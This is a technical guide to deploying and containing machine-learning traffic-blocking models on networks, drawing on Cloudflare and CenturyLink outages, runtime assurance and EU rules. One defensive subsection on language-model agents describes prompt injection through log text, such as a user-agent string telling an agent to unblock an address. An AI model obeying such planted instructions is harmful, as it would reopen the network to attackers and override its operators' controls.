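During shadow mode, staff should check a random sample of the flows that the model would have blocked, along with every case that involves an essential service. They can measure how well the model detects attacks by launching some on their own test machines. Random checks of unflagged traffic would find almost none of the attacks it misses. If the model misses 1,000 attacks a day among 100 million legitimate flows, a sample of 100,000 unflagged flows will contain about one of them.

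### Blocking for a few customers

Some problems appear only when the filter starts blocking. If it blocks a backup program's connection, the program may retry every few seconds, and the model may misclassify the retries as an attack and keep blocking them. In what Pekár and colleagues call a canary deployment, the new model starts with a small part of the traffic and takes on more if the early results are good.

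It's better to apply the model to randomly chosen customers, say 1% of them, than to randomly chosen flows. Engineers can then compare those customers' failed logins, broken connections and help desk calls with everyone else's. If flows are chosen instead, one of a customer's video calls might fail while the next works, and the cause would be hard to find. Hospitals and emergency services can stay out of the early steps, but the evidence about them will then come only from replay and shadow mode.

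Complaints are a crude measure of wrong blocks, partly because many of the people affected will never call. Suppose the operator turns on blocking for 5,000 customers, who would normally make 50 calls to the help desk in four weeks. That number could vary by chance from about 36 to 64, so ten extra calls caused by wrong blocks could easily go unnoticed.

A small group can also miss rare programs. If 50 of the 500,000 customers use a particular medical device, there is about a 60% chance that none of them is in the 1% group. At 10%, the chance falls to about 0.5%. This is a good reason to widen blocking in steps, even after a month without errors at 1%, and to keep the old system ready at each step.

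### Letting some flagged traffic through

Once the model starts blocking, the operator loses the evidence that shadow mode provided, because staff can't observe whether a dropped flow would have proved legitimate. The operator can recover some of this evidence with a holdout, a random share of flagged traffic that the filter lets through and staff monitor.

Suppose the model flags 100,000 flows a day. The filter lets 1,000 of them through, and 20 prove to be legitimate. The estimated share of wrong blocks is 20/1,000, or 2%. For independent flows, the 95% range is approximately:

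2% ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 1.1% to 2.9%

Across all the flagged traffic, a precision of 98% means about 2,000 wrong blocks a day, with a plausible range of 1,100 to 2,900. Even the low end is above the limit of 1,000, so the model should go back to shadow mode.

However, the other 980 flows are attacks that the operator has knowingly let in. That hardly matters in a flood, but one successful data theft could do more harm than all the wrong blocks that the holdout helps to prevent. To reduce this risk, the operator can inspect held-out traffic more closely or limit its speed, and can exclude the most dangerous kinds of attack from the holdout. The estimate then doesn't cover the excluded kinds, so a person has to review those blocks separately.

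Spreading the holdout over time also reduces the harm. Letting through 40 flows a day for 25 days produces the same 1,000 cases but admits only about 39 attacks a day, and the sample covers more kinds of day. However, the operator needs weeks to notice a problem that the larger holdout would reveal by the next morning.

It can help to sample different scores separately. Suppose 90,000 of the flagged flows have very high scores and 10,000 are just above the threshold. The operator lets through 500 from each group and finds 5 legitimate flows in the first and 55 in the second. Pooling the two samples would suggest that 6% of all blocks are wrong. Scaling up each group separately gives the right answer:

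90,000 × 5/500 + 10,000 × 55/500 = 900 + 1,100 = 2,000 wrong blocks

The separate figures also show that raising the threshold past the second group would prevent 1,100 wrong blocks a day but let in 8,900 more attacks.

Deciding which flows were legitimate is harder. At five minutes per case, staff need 83 hours to review 1,000 cases and a little over three hours to review 40. Some cases will remain unclear after review. If staff find 20 legitimate flows among the 1,000 and can't decide about 50 more, the share of wrong blocks in the sample is between 2% and 7%, and the operator should report both figures.

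Small labelling errors matter a great deal when wrong blocks are rare. If reviewers mistake 1% of the 980 attacks for legitimate traffic, they will count about 30 wrong blocks instead of 20, which inflates the estimate by half. Reviewers shouldn't see the model's score, since it may sway them, and two people should check any case that would change the decision.

Reviewers also need to see the whole exchange, because a legitimate login may look like an abandoned attack if the filter lets through one flow and blocks the next. The filter should therefore let through all traffic between the same two machines for about an hour. These flows are not independent, so the operator should count pairs of machines instead of flows, which widens the range.

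Pekár and colleagues suggest another way to get labels, in which reviewers check a few dozen of the model's least certain cases each day. This improves a model efficiently, but it can't replace a random holdout because it leaves out the mistakes the model makes with high confidence. A reviewer would probably never have seen the clinic's upload, which scored 0.97.

### What formal verification can prove

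A live trial tests a model only on the traffic that arrives during the trial. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model gives the right answer for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has recorded. *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) applies it to small neural networks that detect attacks from the first packets of a flow.

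One of their properties, called GoodHTTP, describes ordinary visits to a website. It has the form:

for every flow x in the set S, model(x) = benign

A flow belongs to S if it meets all of these conditions:

- It opens with a standard TCP handshake, in packets of 52, 52 and 40 bytes.
- The client then sends a web request within a certain range of sizes, and the server acknowledges it.
- Enough time has passed since the last flow between the same two addresses.
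- The gaps between packets are short.
- The packet sizes are plausible, and the fifth to tenth packets add up to more than 400 bytes.

A program called a solver then searches S for a flow that the model would flag. If it finds one, engineers can use that flow to retrain the model or correct the property. If the solver shows that no such flow exists, it has proved the property. Some of the properties needed more than 40 rounds of correction because the solver kept finding flows that couldn't exist, such as ones with impossible packet sizes.

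Flood and colleagues proved GoodHTTP for eight networks. The smallest, with about 44,000 adjustable numbers, took 41 seconds. The largest, with 2.8 million, took about five and a half hours, which is 480 times as long for a network 65 times the size. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that complete verification is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, so the time needed can grow explosively in the worst case. Networks with more than a few million neurons remain hard to verify.

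The proof covers only the flows in S. In the test data for flood attacks, 2.2% of benign flows (4,696 of 211,174) met the conditions for benign traffic. The proof does not guarantee that the model won't wrongly block flows among the other 97.8%.

A proof also doesn't show that the property itself is correct. As printed, the paper's property for one kind of web flood labels the traffic benign, which is presumably a misprint. A solver can't detect that kind of mistake. Another property classifies any flow without the exact handshake above as malicious. Many Linux computers open connections with a 60-byte packet, so a model proven to obey this property would flag their ordinary web visits.

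The properties did help in training. When Flood and colleagues added artificial flows generated from these properties to the training data, the model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.91 on attacks from a different public dataset, and from 0.56 to 0.95 on attacks they had generated themselves. Half of the test flows were attacks, and a model that misjudges 9% of the flows in such a test is still far from ready to block traffic.

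They also tried the more common kind of proof, which shows that small changes to a known flow never alter the verdict. The model passed, but this stability did not help it recognise unfamiliar flows in the other dataset, where it scored only 0.58.

Operators would most want to prove that the model will never block a certain essential service. But the same proof guarantees that the model will miss any attack that fits the description of the service. If engineers can describe the service precisely enough for a proof, they can instead put an ordinary rule in front of the model that lets the traffic through. The rule takes a few minutes to add and still works after the vendor retrains the model.

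## Containing failures once the model is blocking

A model can pass every stage of a live trial and still harm users later, because traffic changes and engineers keep changing the files the model reads and the filter that enforces its decisions. An operator therefore needs controls that limit the damage whatever the cause. Some of the best evidence about which controls matter comes from companies' published accounts of their own outages.

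### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, websites that use Cloudflare's proxies returned error pages for about three hours. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive traces the failure to a data file for the learned model that produces Cloudflare's bot scores (Prince, 2025).

The file lists the features the model uses. Software rebuilt it every five minutes from a database and sent it to every machine in the network, so that the model could keep up with new bots. That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions. The program that built the file queried the columns of a table without specifying a database, and the new permissions made underlying copies of that table visible. The file therefore listed features more than once.

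The proxy software had set aside memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit looked generous, but the new file exceeded it. (Prince describes the number of rows as more than doubling. Doubling 60 gives only 120, and he doesn't explain the rest.)

Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy at the time. The newer one could not handle the oversized file, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, which is below the normal scale of 1 to 99. Customers who had rules to block bots therefore blocked people as well. Customers on the older proxy who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

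| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Visitors start to see errors (Prince also gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Staff reduce the damage by moving two internal services off the newer proxy |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the file is the cause and concentrate on restoring an earlier one |
| 14:24 | They stop the software from sending out new files |
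| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

The diagnosis took two hours, partly because staff suspected an attack like the series of very large traffic floods Cloudflare had recently faced. Only some of the database's machines had the new permissions at first, so each rebuild could produce a good file or a bad one, and the whole network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. Mistaking an internal fault for an attack is especially dangerous for an operator with a blocking model, because the natural response to a suspected attack is to block more traffic.

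Explaining the model would not have prevented this. Nothing in Prince's account suggests that the model had learned a shortcut or misclassified anyone's traffic. Even a surrogate tree built the day before that matched the model perfectly would not have revealed the memory limit. The zeros from the older proxy didn't reflect the model's evaluation of the traffic, so a local explanation would have had nothing to explain.

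Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning features off across the network, stop error reports from overloading its machines, and review how each part of the proxy fails.

### Two more outages and the repairs

Cloudflare failed again on 5 December. Engineers were increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They introduced this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch, which disables a rule across the whole network within seconds.

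Nobody had used the switch on a rule of that type before, and doing so triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in the older proxy (Cloudflare, 2025). For about 25 minutes, the failure affected customers who account for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare had not yet finished the repairs it promised in November.

The repair programme itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Engineers had automated a task that staff used to do by hand, removing customers' address blocks from Cloudflare's network on request. The new program was supposed to query a database for the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value empty (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The database software treated this as a request for every block that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the program began deleting them. In 50 minutes it withdrew about 1,100, a quarter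 of the total. After an engineer stopped it, staff needed more than four hours to restore the rest of the service.

Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that it had completed the programme. Most of its configuration changes now go out in stages, and software reverses them if errors rise. If a machine can't read a new file for the bot model, it keeps using the old one, and if it has no old one, it lets the traffic through. By the company's own account, the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it, which the design makes plausible. None of the posts on Cloudflare's outage list after February 2026 is about a failure of its own network. That is mildly encouraging, though the company chooses which failures to write about.

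### A rule that matched too much

These three outages began with faulty software or data. An earlier failure at CenturyLink, one of the world's largest internet carriers, was closer to what a blocking model might cause because it began with a decision to block particular traffic. On 30 August 2020, a filtering rule disrupted CenturyLink's network and many others connected to it for nearly five hours. According to *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis* (Medina and Kesavan, 2020), the request was to block a single IP address, but someone entered the rule with wildcards, which match many values, and the checks that should have stopped it failed.

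CenturyLink sent the rule to its routers with Flowspec, an extension of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange information about the addresses they can reach. Cloudflare's *August 30th 2020* (2020) explains that Flowspec can push firewall rules across a whole network almost instantly, which helps against attacks but makes mistakes dangerous. CenturyLink blamed an "offending flowspec announcement" for interfering with BGP, in a notice quoted in Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* (2020).

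A rule that blocks BGP can be very hard to remove if routers receive it over BGP. A router applies the rule, loses its BGP connection, discards the rule, reconnects and receives the same rule again. The correction has to travel over the connection that keeps failing. Tech Monitor quotes Cloudflare's conjecture that the rule and the load on the routers also made it hard for CenturyLink's engineers to log in to their own equipment. *CenturyLink Outage Causing Internet Wide Problems* (Ullrich, 2020) reports that even after the fix, CenturyLink warned that customers might have to reset connections by hand.

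A full explanation may never be made public. One member of a mailing list for network engineers complained that the public explanation was incomplete. Lewis (2020), in *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues*, replied that the company's own staff might not fully understand what had happened.

### Safeguards against each failure

Simple checks would have caught the bad file in November. Software can count the features, look for duplicates and reject a file that exceeds the limit. It should also use each new file to score a few thousand stored requests and compare the results with the previous day's, because a file of the right size can still contain wrong values. Rules need similar checks. If someone asks to block one address, software can count the addresses the rule matches and reject the rule unless it matches exactly one. If a request contains an empty value, the software should return an error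 rather than a list of everything.

Gradual rollout limits the harm from faults that pass these checks, but it delays protection. Prince argues that Cloudflare has to distribute the bot model's file quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly. A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) conceded that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. An operator might send a new file to 1% of machines, then to 10% after five minutes, and to the rest after another five. Protection against new bots would take ten minutes longer to reach every machine, but a file like the one in November would crash about 1% of the machines instead of all of them. Every change has to go through the same process, including those that seem harmless. Cloudflare's engineers caused the December outage with a change they considered harmless, although they had taken care over another that they considered risky.

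A cap on how much the model may block helps contain faults that nobody predicted. Internet Society's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* describes a similar limit that routers already have, which closes a BGP connection when the other network announces too many address blocks. Verizon had no such limit during an incident in which Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic at the worst point. Tuber and Trumic promise a comparable "circuit breaker" for changes that happen too fast or too broadly. The program in February withdrew about 22 address blocks a minute on average, so a limit of 50 an hour without human approval would have stopped it in under three minutes.

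A cap on blocked traffic is harder to set, because a real flood can make up a large share of the total. Suppose the model can block at most 1% of all flows on the example network, which carries 100 million legitimate flows a day. A flood of 10 million flows would be about 9% of the traffic, so the cap would switch off the filter during the attack.

Counting established users works better. Software can keep a list of machines that completed ordinary exchanges in the past week, and suspend the model's blocks if the filter cuts off more than 0.1% of them within five minutes. Most floods come largely from machines not on the list. The zero scores in November would have tripped this cap almost at once wherever a customer blocked bots. The error pages from the newer proxy would not have tripped it, because they weren't blocks, so the software should count every failed connection.

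An attacker could try to trip the cap, for example by forging packets from established users so that the model blocks those users. When the cap trips, the filter should fall back to fixed rules and rate limits and alert the on-call operator. If it let all traffic through instead, attackers could turn off the defence by tripping the cap.

The model should be unable to block certain traffic. CenturyLink's outage shows that the list of exempt traffic should start with the network's own control traffic, such as BGP between routers and the connections staff use to log in. Hospitals and emergency services should come next. Each exemption should be narrow, perhaps two addresses and a port, because an attacker can use one that is too broad.

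Machines should also keep copies of the last few versions that worked. Each copy has to include the model, its features and its blocking threshold. In November, staff needed 53 minutes to restore an earlier file after identifying the problem. A machine with its own copy could have restored it without waiting for the network.

In May 2026, DENIC, which manages domains ending in .de, published faulty security signatures that made millions of domains unreachable. Cloudflare reports that serving older stored records reduced the impact on users of its DNS lookup service. An old blocklist needs a maximum age, though, because addresses change owners.

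Finally, staff must be able to shut off the model during an outage. In November, many Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the Cloudflare product that checks for human visitors on the login page had failed. Security systems also kept some of the company's own staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 people.

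An operator's shut-off should use a separate connection, such as a mobile line, and a login that doesn't depend on the filter. The person on call at night needs permission to use it without asking anyone. Staff should also test it on every type of rule in advance, since the shut-off caused the outage in December.

### When the detector breaks

If the detector stops working and no earlier version is usable, the filter can either let traffic pass (fail open) or stop it (fail closed). Cloudflare's newer proxy failed closed in November because it crashed. In its December 2025 plan, Cloudflare concluded that the proxy should have let the traffic through with a passable score.

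The rule for blocking a single flow can also settle this choice. Without a detector, the operator's only estimate of the chance that a flow is malicious is the base rate, b. If W is the cost of a wrong block and M the cost of a missed attack, failing closed does less harm when:

b × M > (1 − b) × W, or M / W > (1 − b) / b

The example network has 1,000 legitimate flows for every malicious one. Failing closed is therefore the better choice only if a missed attack does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong block.

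A hospital's public booking site should fail open, because failing closed would turn away every patient. Bots might then copy its pages or try stolen passwords for a few hours, but a limit on login attempts would slow them down.

A remote connection that controls the chemicals in a town's drinking water should fail closed. Perhaps 20 engineers use it each day, and they can phone the plant instead. Even if only one connection in 10,000 is malicious, an intruder who poisons the water does far more harm than 10,000 delayed logins.

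In November, Cloudflare's email filter lost a source of information about senders' addresses but kept delivering mail, with less accurate spam detection. Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identity before they can use a company's internal applications, instead showed an error page to anyone it couldn't check. Both outcomes seem right, because letting a stranger into a company's systems can do far more harm than letting through a little extra spam.

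The usual base rate of attacks may be far too low during a failure, because attackers can notice the failure or cause it. If an unusual request can crash the detector, failing open lets attackers through, while failing closed lets them easily take the service offline. Fixed rules and rate limits that keep running without the detector reduce both risks.

Some of Cloudflare's customers chose to fail open by sending visitors directly to their own servers. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that these moves began at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. The sites came back but lost Cloudflare's bot protection and could be slower. After the social network X switched, for example, the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) reports security experts' warnings that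 such customers may have exposed themselves to malicious traffic that Cloudflare normally blocks. Some customers stayed off Cloudflare for a day or longer.

It's better to decide before an outage, separately for each service, whether to fail open or closed. In December 2025, Cloudflare suggested that some of its products would probably let customers choose. That makes sense because its proxies may protect both a booking site and a water plant.

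### Runtime assurance

Caps and fallbacks are simple forms of runtime assurance, in which checks outside the model can veto, limit or reverse its actions while it runs. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* traces the idea partly to the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes over when the advanced one behaves unsafely. In a blocking system, the simpler controller might be a fixed rate limit.

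The paper, from September 2026, proposes recording the assumptions behind each automated decision. Software would monitor them and reconsider the decision when an assumption no longer holds. Suppose a model blocks an address for a week because the address is taking part in a flood. The recorded assumptions would be that the same company still holds the address and that the flood is continuing. If either becomes false on the second day, the software can lift the block early. This could have helped companies that leased addresses on Italy's anti-piracy blocklist, if the software could have detected the lease.

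Recording assumptions could also reveal conflicts between automated systems. For example, a filter might block half of the requests to a website, and another program might then turn off half of the site's servers because they are idle. Each action makes sense on its own, but when the block ends, all the traffic returns to a site with half its servers. If the second program had recorded that the shutdown depended on the block, software could restart the servers before lifting it.

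The paper contains a use case and an initial formal model, but no experiment. In practice, it is also difficult to know which assumptions to record. Cloudflare's engineers had long assumed that their query would return columns from only one database, and probably no one would have thought to record this. Lifting many blocks at once is also risky, because it could let through a flood that hasn't ended.

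*Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks*, from July 2026, goes further and tests a check on stored data. Its model predicts whether a proposed path through optical fibre will deliver a good enough signal. The dangerous mistake is to approve a bad path. The method selects the model's most uncertain decisions and uses SHAP to find the features that influenced each one. It then makes two checks:

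- The SHAP values of the four most influential features must add up to support the verdict.
- At least one influential feature must be the path's length, its number of fibre sections or how densely the signal packs data, and its influence must make physical sense. For example, a very long path mustn't count as evidence of a good signal.

If a decision fails either check, the system leaves it to a person or a cautious default. The researchers took 30,000 samples from each of two datasets, trained the model on 70% of them and tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits. For comparison, they also deferred every uncertain decision without looking at its explanation. These are the results when they selected the most uncertain 5%:

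| Dataset | Decisions deferred | Reduction in the rate of bad approvals | Loss of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the uncertain ones | 86.90% | 6.50% |
| 1 | Only those that failed a check | 89.67% | 0.86% |
| 2 | All the uncertain ones | 78.92% | 5.06% |
| 2 | Only those that failed a check | 80.94% | 1.81% |

The checks prevented about as many bad approvals as deferring every uncertain decision to people, and left people far less work. But the comparison somewhat favours the checks, because deferring also removed nearly all the cases in which the model wrongly rejected a good path, while the checks removed almost none. Deferring only uncertain approvals, without any explanations, might save much of the same work, but the researchers didn't test this.

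The method may also transfer poorly to blocking. The dental clinic's upload would have passed both checks, because its size and new destination strongly supported the verdict and both are plausible signs of data theft. No law makes a large upload malicious in the way that physics makes a signal weaken over distance. The checks could still catch a block that depends on an irrelevant header field, so an operator might try them in shadow mode.

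The amount of evidence for these ideas varies widely. Operators already use BGP limits and staged releases on working networks. The optical checks have passed an offline test that the researchers call a proof of concept, and the system for tracking assumptions is still a proposal.

### When a language model issues the action

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* also discusses agents built on large language models, which can plan several steps and use other software. An operator might connect an agent to the firewall and ask it to stop an attack. The agent could then write a new rule, change a route or edit the list of protected services, whereas a classifier can only label the traffic it receives.

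The filter has to enforce the limits, because an instruction in the agent's prompt may not stop the agent from exceeding them. The operator can give the agent a few narrow commands, such as "limit traffic from one address to one service for up to ten minutes", and have the filter reject wildcards. The agent's account shouldn't have permission to change the cap, the protected list, the logs or the shut-off.

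An agent that reads logs also reads text written by attackers. For example, a browser's user-agent string can contain any text the user chooses, including an instruction to unblock an address. A language model might follow that instruction, whereas a classifier that receives only packet counts and timings can't. It's safer to remove free text before the agent sees the log, and to treat every rule it proposes as untrusted and test it on stored traffic, even when the agent gives a reason for it.

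Agents also make testing harder. Before the February outage, Cloudflare's engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what would happen when a program changed customers' data by itself. An agent may take many more routes to the same goal, and may choose different ones when a test is repeated, so engineers should run each scenario many times and check that the filter rejects every forbidden action. These precautions are inferred from how such agents work, and an operator would still need to try them on a test network.

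### Noticing when the traffic has changed

A model can also get worse when people start using new programs or old programs change, even if all the software works properly. Engineers call this drift. The most direct way to detect it is to monitor the holdout.

Suppose the filter lets through 40 flagged flows a day and about 2% of them normally prove legitimate, or between five and six a week. If staff investigate whenever they find 12 or more legitimate flows in a week, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every year and a half. If the share of wrong blocks triples to 6%, the average rises to about 17 a week, and staff will investigate in roughly nine weeks out of ten.

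A week is too long to wait if the model is blocking a hospital, so the operator needs faster signals. Test machines can run popular backup, video-calling and game programs all day. If the filter blocks one of these programs, staff know immediately that the block is wrong, without labelling anything. Cloudflare's automated test detected the November outage within about three minutes of customers' visitors seeing the first errors. Test machines will miss programs that nobody thought to install, so software should also look for sudden groups of blocks, such as those affecting the 60 customers who were all uploading to the same medical archive.

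Other signals are less conclusive. A rise in the share of flagged traffic may mean more attacks or more mistakes. A change in the features, such as larger uploads from new cameras, shows that the traffic has changed but not that the model is handling it badly. Watching flows that score just below the blocking threshold is useful. If the scores for a program's traffic rise from 0.2 to 0.9, engineers can investigate before the model blocks it.

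The right response depends on the cause of the failure. After a bad update, the operator should go back to the previous version. This usually doesn't help with drift, because the previous version learned from even older traffic. For drift, the operator should stop the model from blocking the affected kind of traffic and rely on fixed rules and alerts there. If the traffic has changed only temporarily, as during a ticket sale, a short exemption may be enough.

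Engineers can retrain the model later, once staff have collected and labelled examples of the new traffic. They should also test the retrained model on older traffic, in case it has become worse at recognising programs people still use. If only the features have changed and wrong blocks haven't risen, engineers can collect labels and leave the model unchanged.

Under the example network's trial plan, a retrained model takes at least 14 weeks to get from the start of shadow mode to blocking traffic for every customer. If drift pushes each version over its error limit within two months, every new model will be out of date before it finishes the trial. The operator then has to find features that change more slowly, justify a shorter trial for small updates, or limit the model to raising alerts.

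## Notice, appeal and legal duties for wrongly blocked traffic

Test machines and sudden groups of blocks reveal mistakes that affect many people, but the operator usually depends on the customer to report a mistake that affects only them. If the dental clinic's archive had been a small company that no other customer used, its move to new servers would not have caused the surge of blocks that alerted the on-call operator at 2:20. The clinic would have had to discover the block, reach someone who could lift it, and convince them it was a mistake.

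### An appeal from the clinic's side

A dropped upload looks to the clinic like a server that isn't responding. The connection is encrypted, so the operator can't insert a message into it, but it can text the clinic's registered contact and add an entry to the clinic's account page. The text might read, "Since 02:04 we have been stopping uploads from your connection to one server. Reference 7314. If you expected this upload, sign in to your account or call us." The text shouldn't contain a link, because fraudsters send similar messages. The notice also shouldn't go only to the computer that made the upload, because a thief who controls that computer could delete it.

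At 8:30 the practice manager signs in and fills in a short form explaining that the archive has moved. *Best Practices for Blocking Clients by IP Address* (Nottingham, 2026) recommends that services that block addresses publicise a way to challenge a block, such as a web form. This is one engineer's proposal, not an adopted internet standard. The form also has to accept complaints from people who aren't customers, because the archive company has no account with the operator and would never get a text.

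The support agent uses the reference number to find the record of the block. Because a thief could also appeal, the agent calls the clinic back on its registered number and the archive on a number from the company's website, not one supplied in the appeal. The archive confirms its new address. By 8:50 the agent has lifted the block for the clinic and that server, and the clinic can run its backup again.

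Even a fast appeal, decided in 20 minutes, would come too late for a ten-minute block. Appeals therefore matter most for blocks that last for hours or keep recurring. An operator might promise an answer within an hour when a block stops a business from working, and within a day otherwise. Suppose the example network makes 1,000 wrong blocks a day, each affecting a different customer, and one in 20 leads to an appeal. At ten minutes each, those 50 appeals would take more than eight hours of staff time. Owners of infected machines will also appeal, often because they don't know about the infection.

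Nottingham suggests blocking an address for a few minutes at first, then for an hour or two if the abuse continues, and never for more than about a month. This works badly when the model wrongly blocks a program that retries automatically. The clinic's backup software might retry all night, and each attempt would look like continued theft and lengthen the block. The operator can avoid this by requiring a person's approval, or evidence from outside the model, before extending a block past the first hour.

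Lifting the block in one place may not be enough. Other filters may hold copies of the rule, and the training data may still contain the upload labelled as an attack. If the operator reported the archive's address to a shared blocklist, other networks may be blocking it too, so the operator should send a correction to everyone who received the report. Nottingham also advises anyone who relies on another organisation's list to review their decision to use it regularly, which would help when a correction never arrives.

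### A record for every block

The agent could answer quickly only because the system had saved what it did and why. A record for the clinic might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and start time | 7314, 02:04:17 | Matches the complaint to the block |
| Model or rule version | Model 5.2, threshold 0.95 | Lets engineers repeat the decision after retraining |
| Score | 0.97 | Shows how far the flow was above the threshold |
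| Reason | 6 GB upload to a new destination | Gives the customer something to confirm or dispute |
| Scope | The clinic's address to one server | Shows what else the block affects |
| Expiry | 14:04 the same day | Ends the block if nobody reviews it |
| Approver | Automatic, within limits approved by the network manager on 3 March | Identifies who answers for it |
| Notice and appeal | Text sent 02:06, appeal upheld 08:50 | Shows whether the process worked |

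For an automatic block, the approver named in the record should be whoever set the limits. Writing "the system" would be useless, because software can't be held accountable for a decision.

Records of 100,000 blocks a day, at a kilobyte each, would need only 100 megabytes a day. During a flood of ten million flows, the system can keep one record for each rule, with a count and a sample of the traffic it matched. Privacy is a better reason than disk space to limit storage, because the records show which customers contacted which servers. The operator can delete these details once the time for appeals has passed and keep only the totals.

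A longer form suits decisions that affect many customers, such as turning on the model. Vytogiannni and Dekker (2018) provide one in *Guideline on assessing security measures in the context of Article 3(3)*, written for ENISA, the European Union's network security agency. The form covers what triggered the measure, the threat, the alternatives, the side effects customers will notice, how the provider will tell them and whether they can opt out. It has no field for a model's version or score, so it supplements the record of each block.

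### When European law lets a provider block traffic

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2120* (2015), usually called the Open Internet Regulation, requires internet access providers to treat all traffic equally. They may block or slow particular content, applications or services only to obey the law or a court order, to protect security, or to deal with exceptional or temporary congestion. The security exception covers the network, the services that run over it and customers' equipment, and providers can use it only where necessary and "only for as long as necessary".

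These duties apply to companies that sell internet access to the public. A shop that filters visitors to its own website isn't providing internet access, so this regulation doesn't restrict whom it blocks. A university that serves only its own staff and students probably isn't covered either.

BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, publishes guidelines on what the exception allows. BEREC (2020) accepts blocking addresses that are sending an attack, behave suspiciously or show clear signs of belonging to a botnet. Providers may monitor traffic continuously, so a model can run all day, but they should block only when they detect a concrete threat. BEREC also tells national regulators to interpret the exception strictly and ask for justifications, because "security" is broad enough to be used as an excuse. Providers should check the current wording in the updated edition, BEREC (2022).

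The guidelines give no minimum probability for an attack to count as a concrete threat, which matters for a learned model because a high score can correspond to a low probability. As in the earlier calibration example, a score of 0.95 on a live network can mean a probability of only about 2%, which a provider would struggle to call a concrete threat. Evidence that the scores are calibrated would help to justify a block, as would results from a trial on live traffic.

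Vytogiannni and Dekker propose four tests for regulators, which BEREC says they may take into account. Applied to the clinic's block, they might produce these answers:

- **Risk:** Theft of patient records would do serious harm, but the provider also has to show that theft was likely.
- **Effectiveness:** The block stops further copying but can't recover anything already sent.
- **Proportionality:** It covers one customer and one server, which is narrow. A regulator would also ask how much legitimate traffic the same model blocks elsewhere.
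- **Appropriateness:** Holding the connection briefly and calling the clinic might have worked as well.

In one of the two invented examples, a provider closes two ports to stop Mirai from infecting home routers. Few customers need those ports, which counts in the provider's favour. The assessment includes the objection that a permanent block is too long, although the completed form gives an end date one year after the start. Even so, a block should end when the threat does, and a year may be much too long.

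The regulation covers individual blocks in less detail. Providers must explain in their contracts how traffic management could affect the service and customers' privacy, and they must publish this information. They must also have "transparent, simple and efficient" procedures for complaints about these rights. These provisions set no deadline for either duty and don't require providers to notify a customer about each block, so the text to the clinic goes beyond them.

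Blocking traffic under a court order still requires care. In 2022, Austrian providers received orders to block pirate sites at IP addresses that belonged to Cloudflare. TorrentFreak's *IP Address Blocking Banned After Anti-Piracy Court Order Hit Cloudflare* (2023) reports that the providers had no chance to contest the orders and made many innocent sites inaccessible. It also reports that the blocking violated net neutrality, the principle behind the regulation.

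### Which blocking models count as high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III covers AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity (European Union, 2024). Whether a blocking model is high-risk therefore depends mainly on whether it is a safety component.

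The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second condition can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

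*Recital 55*, in the introductory text of the European Union's AI Act, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity or people's health and safety. It excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines make the same distinction. But a recital only helps to interpret the law, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the law's meaning.

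This is how the rules would probably apply to several blocking models:

| Model | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filters floods aimed at an internet provider's customers | Probably not | It is solely for cybersecurity |
| Blocks bots on a shop's website | No | The shop isn't critical infrastructure |
| Slows some traffic to make a network run better | Probably not | Optimisation isn't a safety function |
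| Blocks intruders on the connection that controls a water plant | Unclear | Its purpose is cybersecurity, but a wrong block could endanger people |
| Blocks commands that would put dangerous amounts of chemicals in the water | Probably | It directly protects people's health |

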